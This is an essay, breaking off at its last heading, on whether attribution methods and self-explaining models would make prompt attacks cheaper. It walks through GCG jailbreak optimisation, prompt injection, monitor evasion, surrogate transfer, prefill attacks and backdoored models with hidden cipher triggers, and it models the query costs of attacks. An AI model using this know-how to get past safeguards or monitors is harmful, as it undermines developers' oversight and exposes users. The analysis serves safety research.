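# Predictions of Input Sensitivity as an Aid to Prompt Attacks

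## What input sensitivity is and how prompt attacks search

Input sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when someone changes or removes a given part of its input. Removing some words from a prompt has no visible effect on the reply, while removing others can reverse it. Prompt attacks are inputs that an adversary designs to make a model, or a system built around one, do something its developer or user did not intend. The practical question is whether attacks on a model would take less effort if someone could accurately predict which words control its output.

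Attackers try many versions of a text, and most versions do nothing, so predictions of which words matter should reduce the number of wasted tries. How much the predictions help depends on exactly what they show and how much the attacker could already see without them.

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. An attribution method gives each input token a score for its influence on the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes these scores as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divide up the credit for a single prediction. To explain a whole reply, the method also needs a single number that represents the reply. *Aligning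 What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the reply's log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. The best-known automated jailbreak method tries to minimize the same quantity with its sign reversed.

### Four ways of measuring influence

The most direct way to measure input sensitivity is to delete part of the input and run the model again. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as d(M(x), M(x∖x̃)), the difference between the model's output on the full input x and its output on x without the part x̃. In their test, x is a multiple-choice question and x̃ is a planted hint such as "Hint: B". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint mattered. Deletion doesn't require access to the model's internals,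 but each part tested requires another run, and testing combinations of parts requires many more. One can remove a token, mask it or replace it, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice.

Gradients are a quicker way to measure sensitivity. A gradient is the slope of a score with respect to the input. Words can't be varied continuously, but the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the slope can be taken with respect to those numbers. A single backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input, gives the slopes for every token at once. A common variant multiplies the slope by the embedding. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and a slope describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas removing a word is a large change.

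Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much the processing of one token draws on each of the others. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read them, so they are a popular way to estimate influence. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, caution that attention may correlate with the knowledge under study without being caused by it. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, examined successful jailbreaks of a Llama model in which the attack text came before the request instead of after it. At most layers, the request still received more attention than the attack text, although the model would normally refuse such requests without the attack text.

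The remaining option is to ask the model, which is possible through any chat window. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular, because the answer comes from the same process that the question is about. Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether removing the hint would change its answer. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, in a test built so that about half the answers did change. Self-explainers, which are copies of a model trained to state what the original's outputs depend on, do far better.

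The harmless sentence "The soup was good, really good" is enough to compare these methods, using a toy program that estimates the probability that a review is positive. Each "good" adds 4 points, every other word adds nothing, and a standard logistic curve converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 points gives 50%, 4 gives 98.2% and 8 gives 99.97%.

Three correct calculations give very different scores for the first "good". Deleting either "good" alone lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, so each looks nearly irrelevant, but deleting both lowers it to 50%. The gradient is even smaller, about 0.0013 at the full sentence if one treats a word's presence as a number from 0 to 1, because the curve has levelled off. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) lists this effect, saturation, among the main difficulties of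 attribution for text. A Shapley value, which averages a word's contribution over every order in which one could add the words, gives each "good" 25 percentage points.

The toy model has no attention weights and cannot answer questions. A real model given the same sentence might well put heavy attention on "the" or the comma. If asked which word determined its output, it would probably answer "good", because a person would say that. The answer would be right even though the model had not measured anything.

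Real methods disagree similarly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) traces part of the inconsistency to the methods' built-in biases toward certain words and positions in the text. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which method is correct usually badly posed, because the methods compute different quantities and all rely on assumptions. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is what would happen if someone changed the word. The distinction matters a good deal for attackers, who need to predict the effect of an edit rather than divide credit fairly among the words.

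There is also evidence that attribution methods give wrong results, at least on long prompts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long unrelated text and asked the model for it. Only the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the final question should get credit for the answer. They tried seven attribution methods, mainly on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Even on short prompts, more than half the credit went to irrelevant text, much of it to words like "the" and "of" and to sentence breaks. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than spreading credit evenly. The test assumes that the filler has no influence at all, which is reasonable but not certain for a lookup task. A newer method from Zhang and colleagues, which adjusts attention and measures the effect on the output, scored 10 to 30% better.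 The approach in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though Liu and colleagues still describe finding the most influential tokens as challenging.

### Where to edit and what to write there

An attacker editing a prompt has to decide where to edit and what to write there. Even with perfect measurements, most attribution would help only with deciding where. *Position importance* is how much a token already in the prompt matters, and *replacement value* is how much a particular new token would help in a given place.

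In an example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an early attack on text classifiers, a negative film review calls "Enigma" a good name for a movie so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" makes a sentiment classifier label the review positive. Deleting "good" would presumably have made the review look more negative, so a deletion test would flag the word as important but wouldn't identify "terrific" as a useful replacement. Useful replacements can also be rare. With rules to preserve the meaning, such as requiring a similar word of the same part of speech, Ebrahimi and colleagues could build only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

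Some attacks on classifiers combine the two quantities explicitly. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024), a study of Tibetan text, adapts a 2019 formula by Ren and colleagues to decide which syllables to change first:

H = softmax(S) × ΔP*

Here S is position importance, the fall in the probability of the correct label when the program blanks out a syllable. Softmax rescales these scores into positive weights that sum to one. ΔP* is replacement value, the effect of the substitute syllable. Because the formula multiplies the weights by ΔP*, a very important syllable with no useful substitute ranks near the bottom of the list.

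People who write such examples by hand also have to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that human attempts succeeded more often when the replaced words were more important. The correlation was 0.26, so word importance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in success (0.26 squared). The choice of substitute is an obvious candidate for explaining some of the rest.

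Deletion, attention and a model's self-explanations all describe tokens already in the prompt. The backward pass that computes gradients also gives slopes for absent tokens. HotFlip uses these slopes to estimate the replacement value of every possible swap at once, subtracting the slope for the old character or word from the slope for the new one. One could also ask a model to predict replacement values in words, but Li and colleagues trained their explainers on a different question, and this one has as many answers per position as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

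The gap is widest for attacks that leave the user's request alone and attach new tokens to it. Scores for the words of the request then say little about which tokens to attach. (Eddoubi and colleagues use "token position" for something else again, namely whether the whole block of attack tokens stands before or after the request.)

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, divert it from the user's task. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this *indirect* prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and attributes it to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an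 attacker disguises database commands as data.

A monitor is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm. To evade one, an attacker has to find harmful material that the monitor scores as harmless. This depends on how the monitor's score changes with its input, so even perfect predictions of the chat model's sensitivity may not help. An attacker who has to get past both needs predictions for each. Someone writing a prompt injection controls the planted document but usually cannot see the rest of the prompt.

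Access matters as much as the type of attack. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its replies. NIST places a range of grey-box cases in between, and notes that query access also varies because some services return token probabilities and others only text. This makes a large difference when measuring influence by deletion. An attacker who gets probabilities can measure how much each deletion changes them, while one who gets only text learns just whether the reply changed. In the soup example, deleting either "good" would appear to do nothing from the text alone.

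Rezaee and colleagues point out that closed interfaces also rule out access to gradients and attention weights. They instead collect prompts and replies from the closed model and train a separate, small model on them to predict which sentences in a prompt are influential. This method still needs queries to the closed model to collect training data, but not to make predictions. The predictions reflect observed associations rather than tested causes.

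An attacker can also develop an attack on a surrogate, an open model studied in place of the closed target, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. NIST gives transfer as the reason open-weight models offer a route into closed systems. An attacker with a good surrogate already has gradients and can rerun the surrogate as often as their hardware allows. A sensitivity predictor would help them only if its predictions took less compute than measuring the surrogate, were better than those measurements, or described the real target more closely than the surrogate does.

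### What an attack costs

An attack uses up queries, computing time and human skill, in very different proportions.

Queries are calls to the target model. Providers charge for them, limit their rate and can notice odd patterns in them, so an attacker works within a query budget. Computing time is work on the attacker's own machines. In one harmless example, Shin and colleagues searched for prompts that would get a model to reveal the sentiment of film reviews, and trying out their various settings took two days on eight graphics cards of the time. Human skill is the hardest to measure. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote that earlier jailbreaks had needed "significant human ingenuity". Once researchers publish working code, as Zou and colleagues did, later users need much less skill.

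Using less of one of these resources means using more of another, so reducing one may not matter to a particular attacker. For example, a tool that halves computing time does little for someone whose account gets blocked after fifty queries.

Any statement about an attack's cost also needs a measure of what the attack achieved. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, but studies differ in what they count. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so even pure nonsense counts as a success. Eddoubi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies instead. They tested attack text optimised to stand before the request on Vicuna, an open chat model.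 The success rate was 83% when they tested the text only in that position, and 99% when they tested it both before and after the request and counted a success in either position. The second figure allows two tries per case with the same attack text. Success rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing costs unless the rules and the number of tries match.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

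Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard example of an automated search for prompts. It needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily to the final target. The procedure is not specific to harmful goals. It can also be used to find a few extra tokens that make a model reply "Good morning" to whatever the user asks.

The search needs a score to lower. GCG uses the negative log-probability of the target reply. For a prompt x and a target reply of m tokens y₁ to yₘ,

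L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

L is 0 if the model is certain to give the target reply, about 0.7 if the probability is one half, and about 13.8 if it is one in a million. The score therefore shows progress that a yes-or-no test would miss, long before the model produces the reply.

With some filler tokens in place as a starting point, each round goes as follows:

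1. Compute the gradient of L over possible swaps. For each place that the search may edit, this gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how L would change if that token stood there.
2. Keep a shortlist of the most promising swaps for each place.
3. Draw a random sample from the shortlist, run the model on each of the resulting prompts and compute the true value of L.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest true value, and start the next round from there.

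The exact test is necessary because the gradient gives only a linear estimate, extrapolated from the slope at the current token. Another token may be far away, where the slope is quite different. Testing every swap exactly would take too much compute, so the search also needs a shortlist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten places to edit, there are 500,000 possible single swaps in every round, and the gradient ranks them all using roughly the compute of one forward and one backward pass.

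GCG builds on a series of earlier methods, starting with HotFlip, which used gradients to choose single swaps. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) followed, and defined universal triggers as token sequences that push a model towards a specific prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. In 2020, AutoPrompt used the trigger search for benign purposes. GCG changed AutoPrompt mainly by comparing swaps at all positions in each round, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance.

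Zou and colleagues report that, with that last change, GCG succeeded 88% of the time at making Vicuna produce exact target strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. They found a large advantage even when both methods ran the same number of exact tests per round. So the choice of where to edit seems to matter a great deal to this kind of search. GCG chooses the place and the token together by comparing specific swaps, without separately ranking places by importance.

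GCG tests every swap exactly before adopting it, which also limits how much a better predictor could help. Bad guesses waste runs of the model but do not corrupt the result. Zou and colleagues note that the exact tests take up by far the most computation, and a more accurate predictor would save some of those runs. How many it would save depends on how good the gradient's guesses already are, which experimenters have checked by replacing them with other guesses, including random ones.

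## How accurately models can report what their outputs depend on

Ordinary language models are poor at reporting what their outputs depend on, but training can make them much better at it. The most direct evidence is the planted-hint test by Li and colleagues. How much this kind of training could help an attacker depends on whether the improved accuracy extends from planted hints to refusals, and on whether someone without the target's weights could achieve it too.

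### Predicting the effect of a hint

The questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Li and colleagues ran the target model, Qwen3-8B, on each question with and without the hint. The correct explanation states whether removing the hint changes the answer and which letter the model outputs without it. They used 12,642 examples for training and held out 1,395 for testing.

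They then trained other models, the explainers, to write the correct explanation after seeing the question and the hint, without running the target. Training lowers this quantity:

L = −E[log p(e | x, x̃)]

As before, x is the full prompt and x̃ is the hint. The correct explanation is e, and p is the probability that the explainer assigns to it. E is the average over the training examples. GCG lowers the same kind of score by changing the prompt, whereas explainer training lowers it by changing the weights.

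The table shows the results in percent, including those from a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The score for "whether the answer changes" is an F1 score averaged over the two outcomes, and penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

| Target | Explainer | Whether the answer changes | Answer without the hint | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 87.0 | 90.6 | 83.4 |
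| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 70.5 | 71.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 44.4 | 35.3 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 74.2 | 75.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.3 | 67.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 33.4 | 15.5 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference for both models. The 8.9% for untrained Qwen looks too low beside the other figures. Untrained Qwen nearly always predicted no change, and it named the right letter on 96.4% of the questions where the hint made no difference. It should therefore have been fully right on at least a fifth of all questions. It was still a bad predictor, because it named the right letter on only 10.3% of the questions where the hint mattered.

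The mix of questions also affects how impressive the scores are. Li and colleagues aimed for an even split between changed and unchanged answers, but by their counts the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of the 1,395 test questions, or two-thirds. An explainer that always predicted a change would be right two-thirds of the time about whether the answer changed, although its F1 score would be only 40.

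Li and colleagues tested nothing adversarial, and their experiment differs greatly from an attack. Each question to the explainer names the part to remove, so the explainer never has to find the influential words, let alone rank every token. Each prompt contains one hint, always in the same place and in nearly the same words, and the output is a single letter.

The researchers also left the target frozen and trained only a copy, so the copy's explanations describe the original model, not itself. That would suit an attacker, who wants to know about a model already in use. But making the copy requires the target's weights, or at least access to the provider's service for fine-tuning it.

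### Privileged access or good guessing

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between 83.4% and 58.1% as support for what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The term "privileged access" comes from philosophy. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour but others have to infer from outward signs.

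The rival view is that explainers learn correlations visible in a model's behavior, such as that hints sway it more often on hard questions. Any capable model could learn these correlations from enough examples.

The sceptical view is the more worrying one for prompt attacks. If outside correlations are enough, someone who can only query a closed model could record how it responds to edits and train an open model on the records. At the scale of Li and colleagues' experiment, this would take about 25,000 calls, two for each training example. If the accuracy instead depends on privileged access, only people who can train a copy of the target can get the best predictions. Llama's 58.1% accuracy on Qwen roughly indicates what an outsider could get.

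The results with Llama as the target make the advantage look smaller. Llama explained itself better than Qwen explained it, by 63.8% to 56.7%, even though Qwen was the stronger explainer overall. But the gap was only about three points on whether the answer would change. Most of Llama's advantage came from naming the answer it would give without the hint, which a copy of Llama could do by answering the question while ignoring the hint. An attacker looking for influential words would care mainly about whether the answer would change, where the advantage was small.

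Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared self-prediction with prediction by another model. They trained models on about 30,000 questions about the models' own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of a reply would be, and trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

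But the advantage disappeared on the task most like Li and colleagues' experiment. When Binder and colleagues asked whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The two studies therefore disagree about whether a model is the better judge of when a hint will sway it, but their tasks differ enough that both results could be correct.

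Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own reply by simulating it. The model may internally work out the start of the reply and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why the trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. A model might be able to predict a refusal this way, since refusals are often recognisable from their first few words, but it would be much harder to predict whether a long reply would contain what an attacker wants.

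If simulation is the mechanism, an explainer's accuracy should depend on how similar its computations are to the target's, and the two need not be the same model. Li and colleagues found evidence for this in a separate test, where explainers described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 against 76.2 on a 100-point scale). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B got at most 74.1, and Qwen3-8B got 70.3. An attacker might therefore do nearly as well with a close relative of the target as with the target itself, which matters for the many products built on open models.

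Members of the same group have since studied what happens to the copy. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original answers to hinted questions and penalised it for drifting away from those answers, but it still drifted somewhat. Although it had trained only on explanations of the original answers, its explanations matched its new answers about 88% of the time and the original ones 78.5% of the time. Where the new and original answers differed, the explanation matched the new one in 79% of cases. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to report on itself, but the drift is a source of error for anyone using the copy to predict the original.

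Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism. They transplanted internal values from one run of the model into another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.20 before training and 0.89 after. The explanations therefore seem to draw on the same computation as the answers, which would be surprising if the model had learned only outside correlations.

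*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that a model can learn to report an internal signal correctly without using the signal, by relying on something that usually accompanies it. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model's report depends on the signal it describes. Altering the signal during training reduced the problem, but the benefit did not extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

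In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked untrained models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. They also point out that two models can differ in training data and in what they learn easily, so a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model does without introspecting.

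A related dispute concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found that models could judge other models' temperatures just as well. A model told to write a "factual" sentence tends to report a low temperature, which anyone could guess from the instruction. Their paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposes that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. An attacker would want to know much the same thing about a model's explanations of itself before using them.

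In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated experiments in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from their own internal values. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. In one test, Gemma-3-27B had scored 48% and 42% on two sets of labels, and the best classifiers scored 57% and 50%. These models had no special training, so the result does not directly undermine Li and colleagues' trained explainers. Adding an input-only classifier to the hint experiment would still be useful, because it would show how much of the 58.1% requires a language model.

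Singh and colleagues also discuss one of the best-known positive results, from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to randomly chosen numbers. The models then reported those numbers accurately. Nobody could have guessed the numbers from the input, but the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened.

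Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal representation of a concept into Claude models, which sometimes noticed and named it. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in those cases too. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise argues that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. An attacker could not work out which words to change from a report that something is unusual.

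Ordinary explanations also seem to contain some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models could predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from one written by a model of another family that had given the same answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. The case for privileged access is strongest for trained models predicting short outputs, and it doesn't require anything like human self-awareness.

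### Refusals, triggers and attacks

Predictions of refusal are more directly relevant to jailbreaking. Gondil's *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked four models, none trained to predict their own behaviour, whether they would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

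These figures are much higher than the untrained scores on hints, but the task is easier. Most of the requests were ones that a model almost always refuses or almost always answers, and a person could sort many of them by how harmful they sound. Gondil did not test whether an outside predictor would do as well. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 78% on requests that a model usually but not always answered. An attacker works near this boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change of wording might change the result. GPT-5.2 gave the maximum confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, so high confidence was not a reliable guide either. The models predicted only whether they would refuse, not which words would make them do so.

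Guo and colleagues came closer to that question by training Qwen3-8B to say whether its refusal depended on a stated user role, for example that the user works with children. They used 14,624 harmless and 8,812 harmful prompts. Without training, the model's explanations matched its behaviour only 14 to 18% of the time across this task and two others. Training helped, but there were hardly any examples in which removing the role would have turned the reply into a refusal, and the explainer never learned to predict this outcome. A jailbreaker would most want to know about these cases, because in them the role got the model to comply.

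The gap follows from the training. If a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt regardless of the stated role, changing the role almost never changes the response, so the explainer can score well by always predicting no change. A model that resists attacks therefore provides few useful examples for training a predictor of its weak points. An attacker might find rare successes with more queries, but someone who has already collected many working attacks has less need of a predictor.

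Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied prefill attacks, in which the attacker chooses the opening words of the model's reply. After the attacks, they asked each of ten open models whether it had meant to say what it said. Among replies where the attack had changed the model's safety behaviour, the models claimed on average that 25.3% were intended.

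When a model disowned a reply, it often gave safety or policy as the reason, or simply wrote that the reply was unintended. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal nearly eliminated the difference between how models described forced and ordinary replies. The Qwen models also showed almost no difference when the forced openings were harmless, so they seem to have been responding to harmful content rather than detecting that someone else had written the opening.

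Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to answer this question correctly. The reports became more accurate on all models with 8 billion parameters or more, but prefill attacks also became more successful on most of the models. The largest increase was 28.6 percentage points, on Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the same weights produce both the report and the original reply. So training a model to report on itself could make some attacks easier even if no attacker reads the reports. The finding may not apply to other kinds of self-report training, and they tested only one lightweight method of adjusting the weights.

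Another possible use is finding hidden triggers. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular kind of input sets off some other behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of add-on weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. The training examples included conditional behaviours, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, with ten guesses per model, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

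In a test that resembled a real attack, the method was better at identifying the hidden behaviour than its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. With five guesses, the method identified the hidden compliance 57.8% of the time on average, but the cipher never appeared in the models' reports. The cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to produce. The warning would still be useful to an auditor, but an attacker who didn't know the cipher could do little with it.

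Results also vary widely between models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the same method to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and got report rates from zero to 100%. Larger models seem to report more accurately. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on new behaviours of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Most of the evidence on trained self-reports comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it may understate what the leading models can do.

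### Asking for the edit itself

Everything so far concerns the effect of text already in the input, or general habits of behaviour. There is less research on replacement value, which is how much a particular new token would help. In the closest test, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to change an input so that their own answer would flip. The tasks were simple predictions from a few facts, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns over $50,000. The researchers had run each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

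Models could easily flip their answers with large changes. On the income task, 97.1% of their suggestions worked, but across all tasks only 2.9% were the smallest possible change. Asked to push a predicted house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house the task allowed. When Mayne and colleagues told the models to make the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36.3%, and the share of suggestions across all tasks that were the smallest possible change rose to 14.9%.

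A jailbreaker has a similar problem, because a useful edit has to turn a refusal into an answer while leaving the request essentially intact. Replacing the request with a harmless one easily gets an answer, but not the one the jailbreaker wants. The models were bad at finding small edits even for questions about income. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often propose edits that change their decisions, so this ability may be improving. Neither study trained the models for the task, and the hint experiment suggests that training could matter more than size.

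Li and colleagues suggest a more direct possibility, that similar training could teach models to "surface adversarial triggers", meaning to name inputs that would set off unwanted behaviour, but they do not try it. A brief search of research preprints found no experiment that gave an attacker a model trained to explain itself and measured whether attacks took fewer queries or less computing time.

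## How much accurate predictions could save in principle

Without such an experiment, a simple model of query counts, using invented numbers, can at least illustrate when predictions would save an attacker many queries and when they would save hardly any.

### A cost model for choosing where to edit

Suppose a prompt has n words and k of them matter. An edit to a word that matters has the desired effect with probability p, and an edit to any other word does nothing. An attacker who edits words at random picks one that matters k/n of the time, so the search takes n/(kp) tries on average. Now suppose the attacker has a ranking of the words by importance, with precision q, meaning that a share q of the top-ranked words matter. Editing only the top-ranked words takes 1/(qp) tries on average.

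With n = 40, k = 4, p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, blind editing takes 50 tries and guided editing takes 6.25. The ranking is eight times as precise as random guessing (0.8 against 0.1), so it cuts the number of tries by a factor of eight. Even a perfect ranking could cut it only by a factor of ten.

But the ranking may itself cost queries. Deleting each word in turn takes 40, not counting the run on the original prompt, and brings the total to 46.25. Most of the saving therefore disappears unless the ranking comes free. The result also depends on how often edits work, as this table of average query counts shows:

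| Chance that an edit to an important word works (p) | Blind editing | Free ranking | Ranking by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 6.25 | 46.25 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 62.5 | 102.5 |

Rankings are most useful against models that resist edits, because the 40 queries needed to rank by deletion are few compared with the number that failed edits would otherwise use. If edits usually work, ranking by deletion wastes queries.

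At p = 0.2, a ranking that requires no deletions would need a precision of only 0.11, barely better than guessing, to match the total for the accurate ranking that requires 40 deletions.

### Cheaper rankings

Testing words in groups can take fewer queries than deleting them one at a time. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removed random selections of sentences from a text, recorded how the probability of the model's reply changed, and fitted a formula that gives most sentences no weight. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. If the same ratio held for 40 words, the ranking would take about 13 queries and the whole search about 19, though group testing usually helps less with short lists. The method needs the probability of the reply, which only some services return.

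People who run the model themselves have better options. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) used deletions on training texts to learn how much to trust each of the model's attention heads, the components that produce attention weights. Ranking the parts of a new text then takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the attention weights anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals. The rankings were about as accurate as those from methods that make many deletions for every text, and took several times less computation.

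Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that estimating the effect of deleting each word need not take more runs as the prompt gets longer. The number of runs depends on how much error the user accepts. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that complicated interactions between words contribute little. The method requires gradients and a way to partially suppress words inside the model. It is mainly useful for long texts, because keeping the error small for a 40-word prompt could take as many runs as deleting each word in turn.

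### How the assumptions bias the result

The cost model assumes that words have independent effects. This was nearly true in the *ContextCite* example, where removing both influential sentences had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. *ContextCite* measured effects in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. The two uses of "good" in the soup sentence are also independent on this scale, but an attacker who sees only text would rank both at the bottom. When words are redundant in this way, q falls and the cost model overstates how much a deletion ranking would save.

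The assumption that one edit is enough, by contrast, understates the savings. Suppose two important words have to change at once, each edit works with probability 0.2, and the attacker can't see partial success. Only one in 130 pairs of words contains two important ones, so blind editing takes 3,250 tries on average. Guided editing takes about 39, or 79 including the deletions. If the attacker can see partial progress, they can make the edits one at a time, which narrows the gap to about 115 tries for blind editing and 12.5 for guided editing. The first edit may also change which words matter and make the original ranking less accurate, which is why Ebrahimi and colleagues compute new gradients after each change.

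One edit is sometimes enough to change a simple classifier's output. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), swapping one token reversed a sentiment classifier's output on 31.7% of the examples. When the researchers altered the classifier to give misleading gradients, reversing the output on a similar share took two swaps. Automated jailbreak searches such as GCG generally make many swaps.

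The cost model also assumes that few words matter. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested this on machine-optimized prompts that imitate the effect of ordinary ones. The researchers replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the language model's predictions changed. The optimized prompts depended on all their tokens more than ordinary prompts did, although the researchers had suspected that only a few tokens mattered. If nearly every token matters, even a perfect ranking of positions saves almost nothing, so the cost model overstates the savings for this kind of text.

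Fixing p can bias the result in either direction. Suppose p is 0.35 for half of all prompts and 0.05 for the other half, which still averages 0.2. Blind editing then takes 114 tries on average, while ranking by deletion takes 54 queries in total, so ranking the words first looks much better than in the main example. But the most important words may also be the hardest to change usefully. In a request for a soup recipe, "soup" probably matters most, but changing it produces a recipe for something else.

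People also don't edit at random. Someone who can guess the important words with a precision of 0.4 needs 12.5 tries, and the ranking only halves that number. So the factor of eight is probably too high for prompts that a person can understand.

### Choosing what to write

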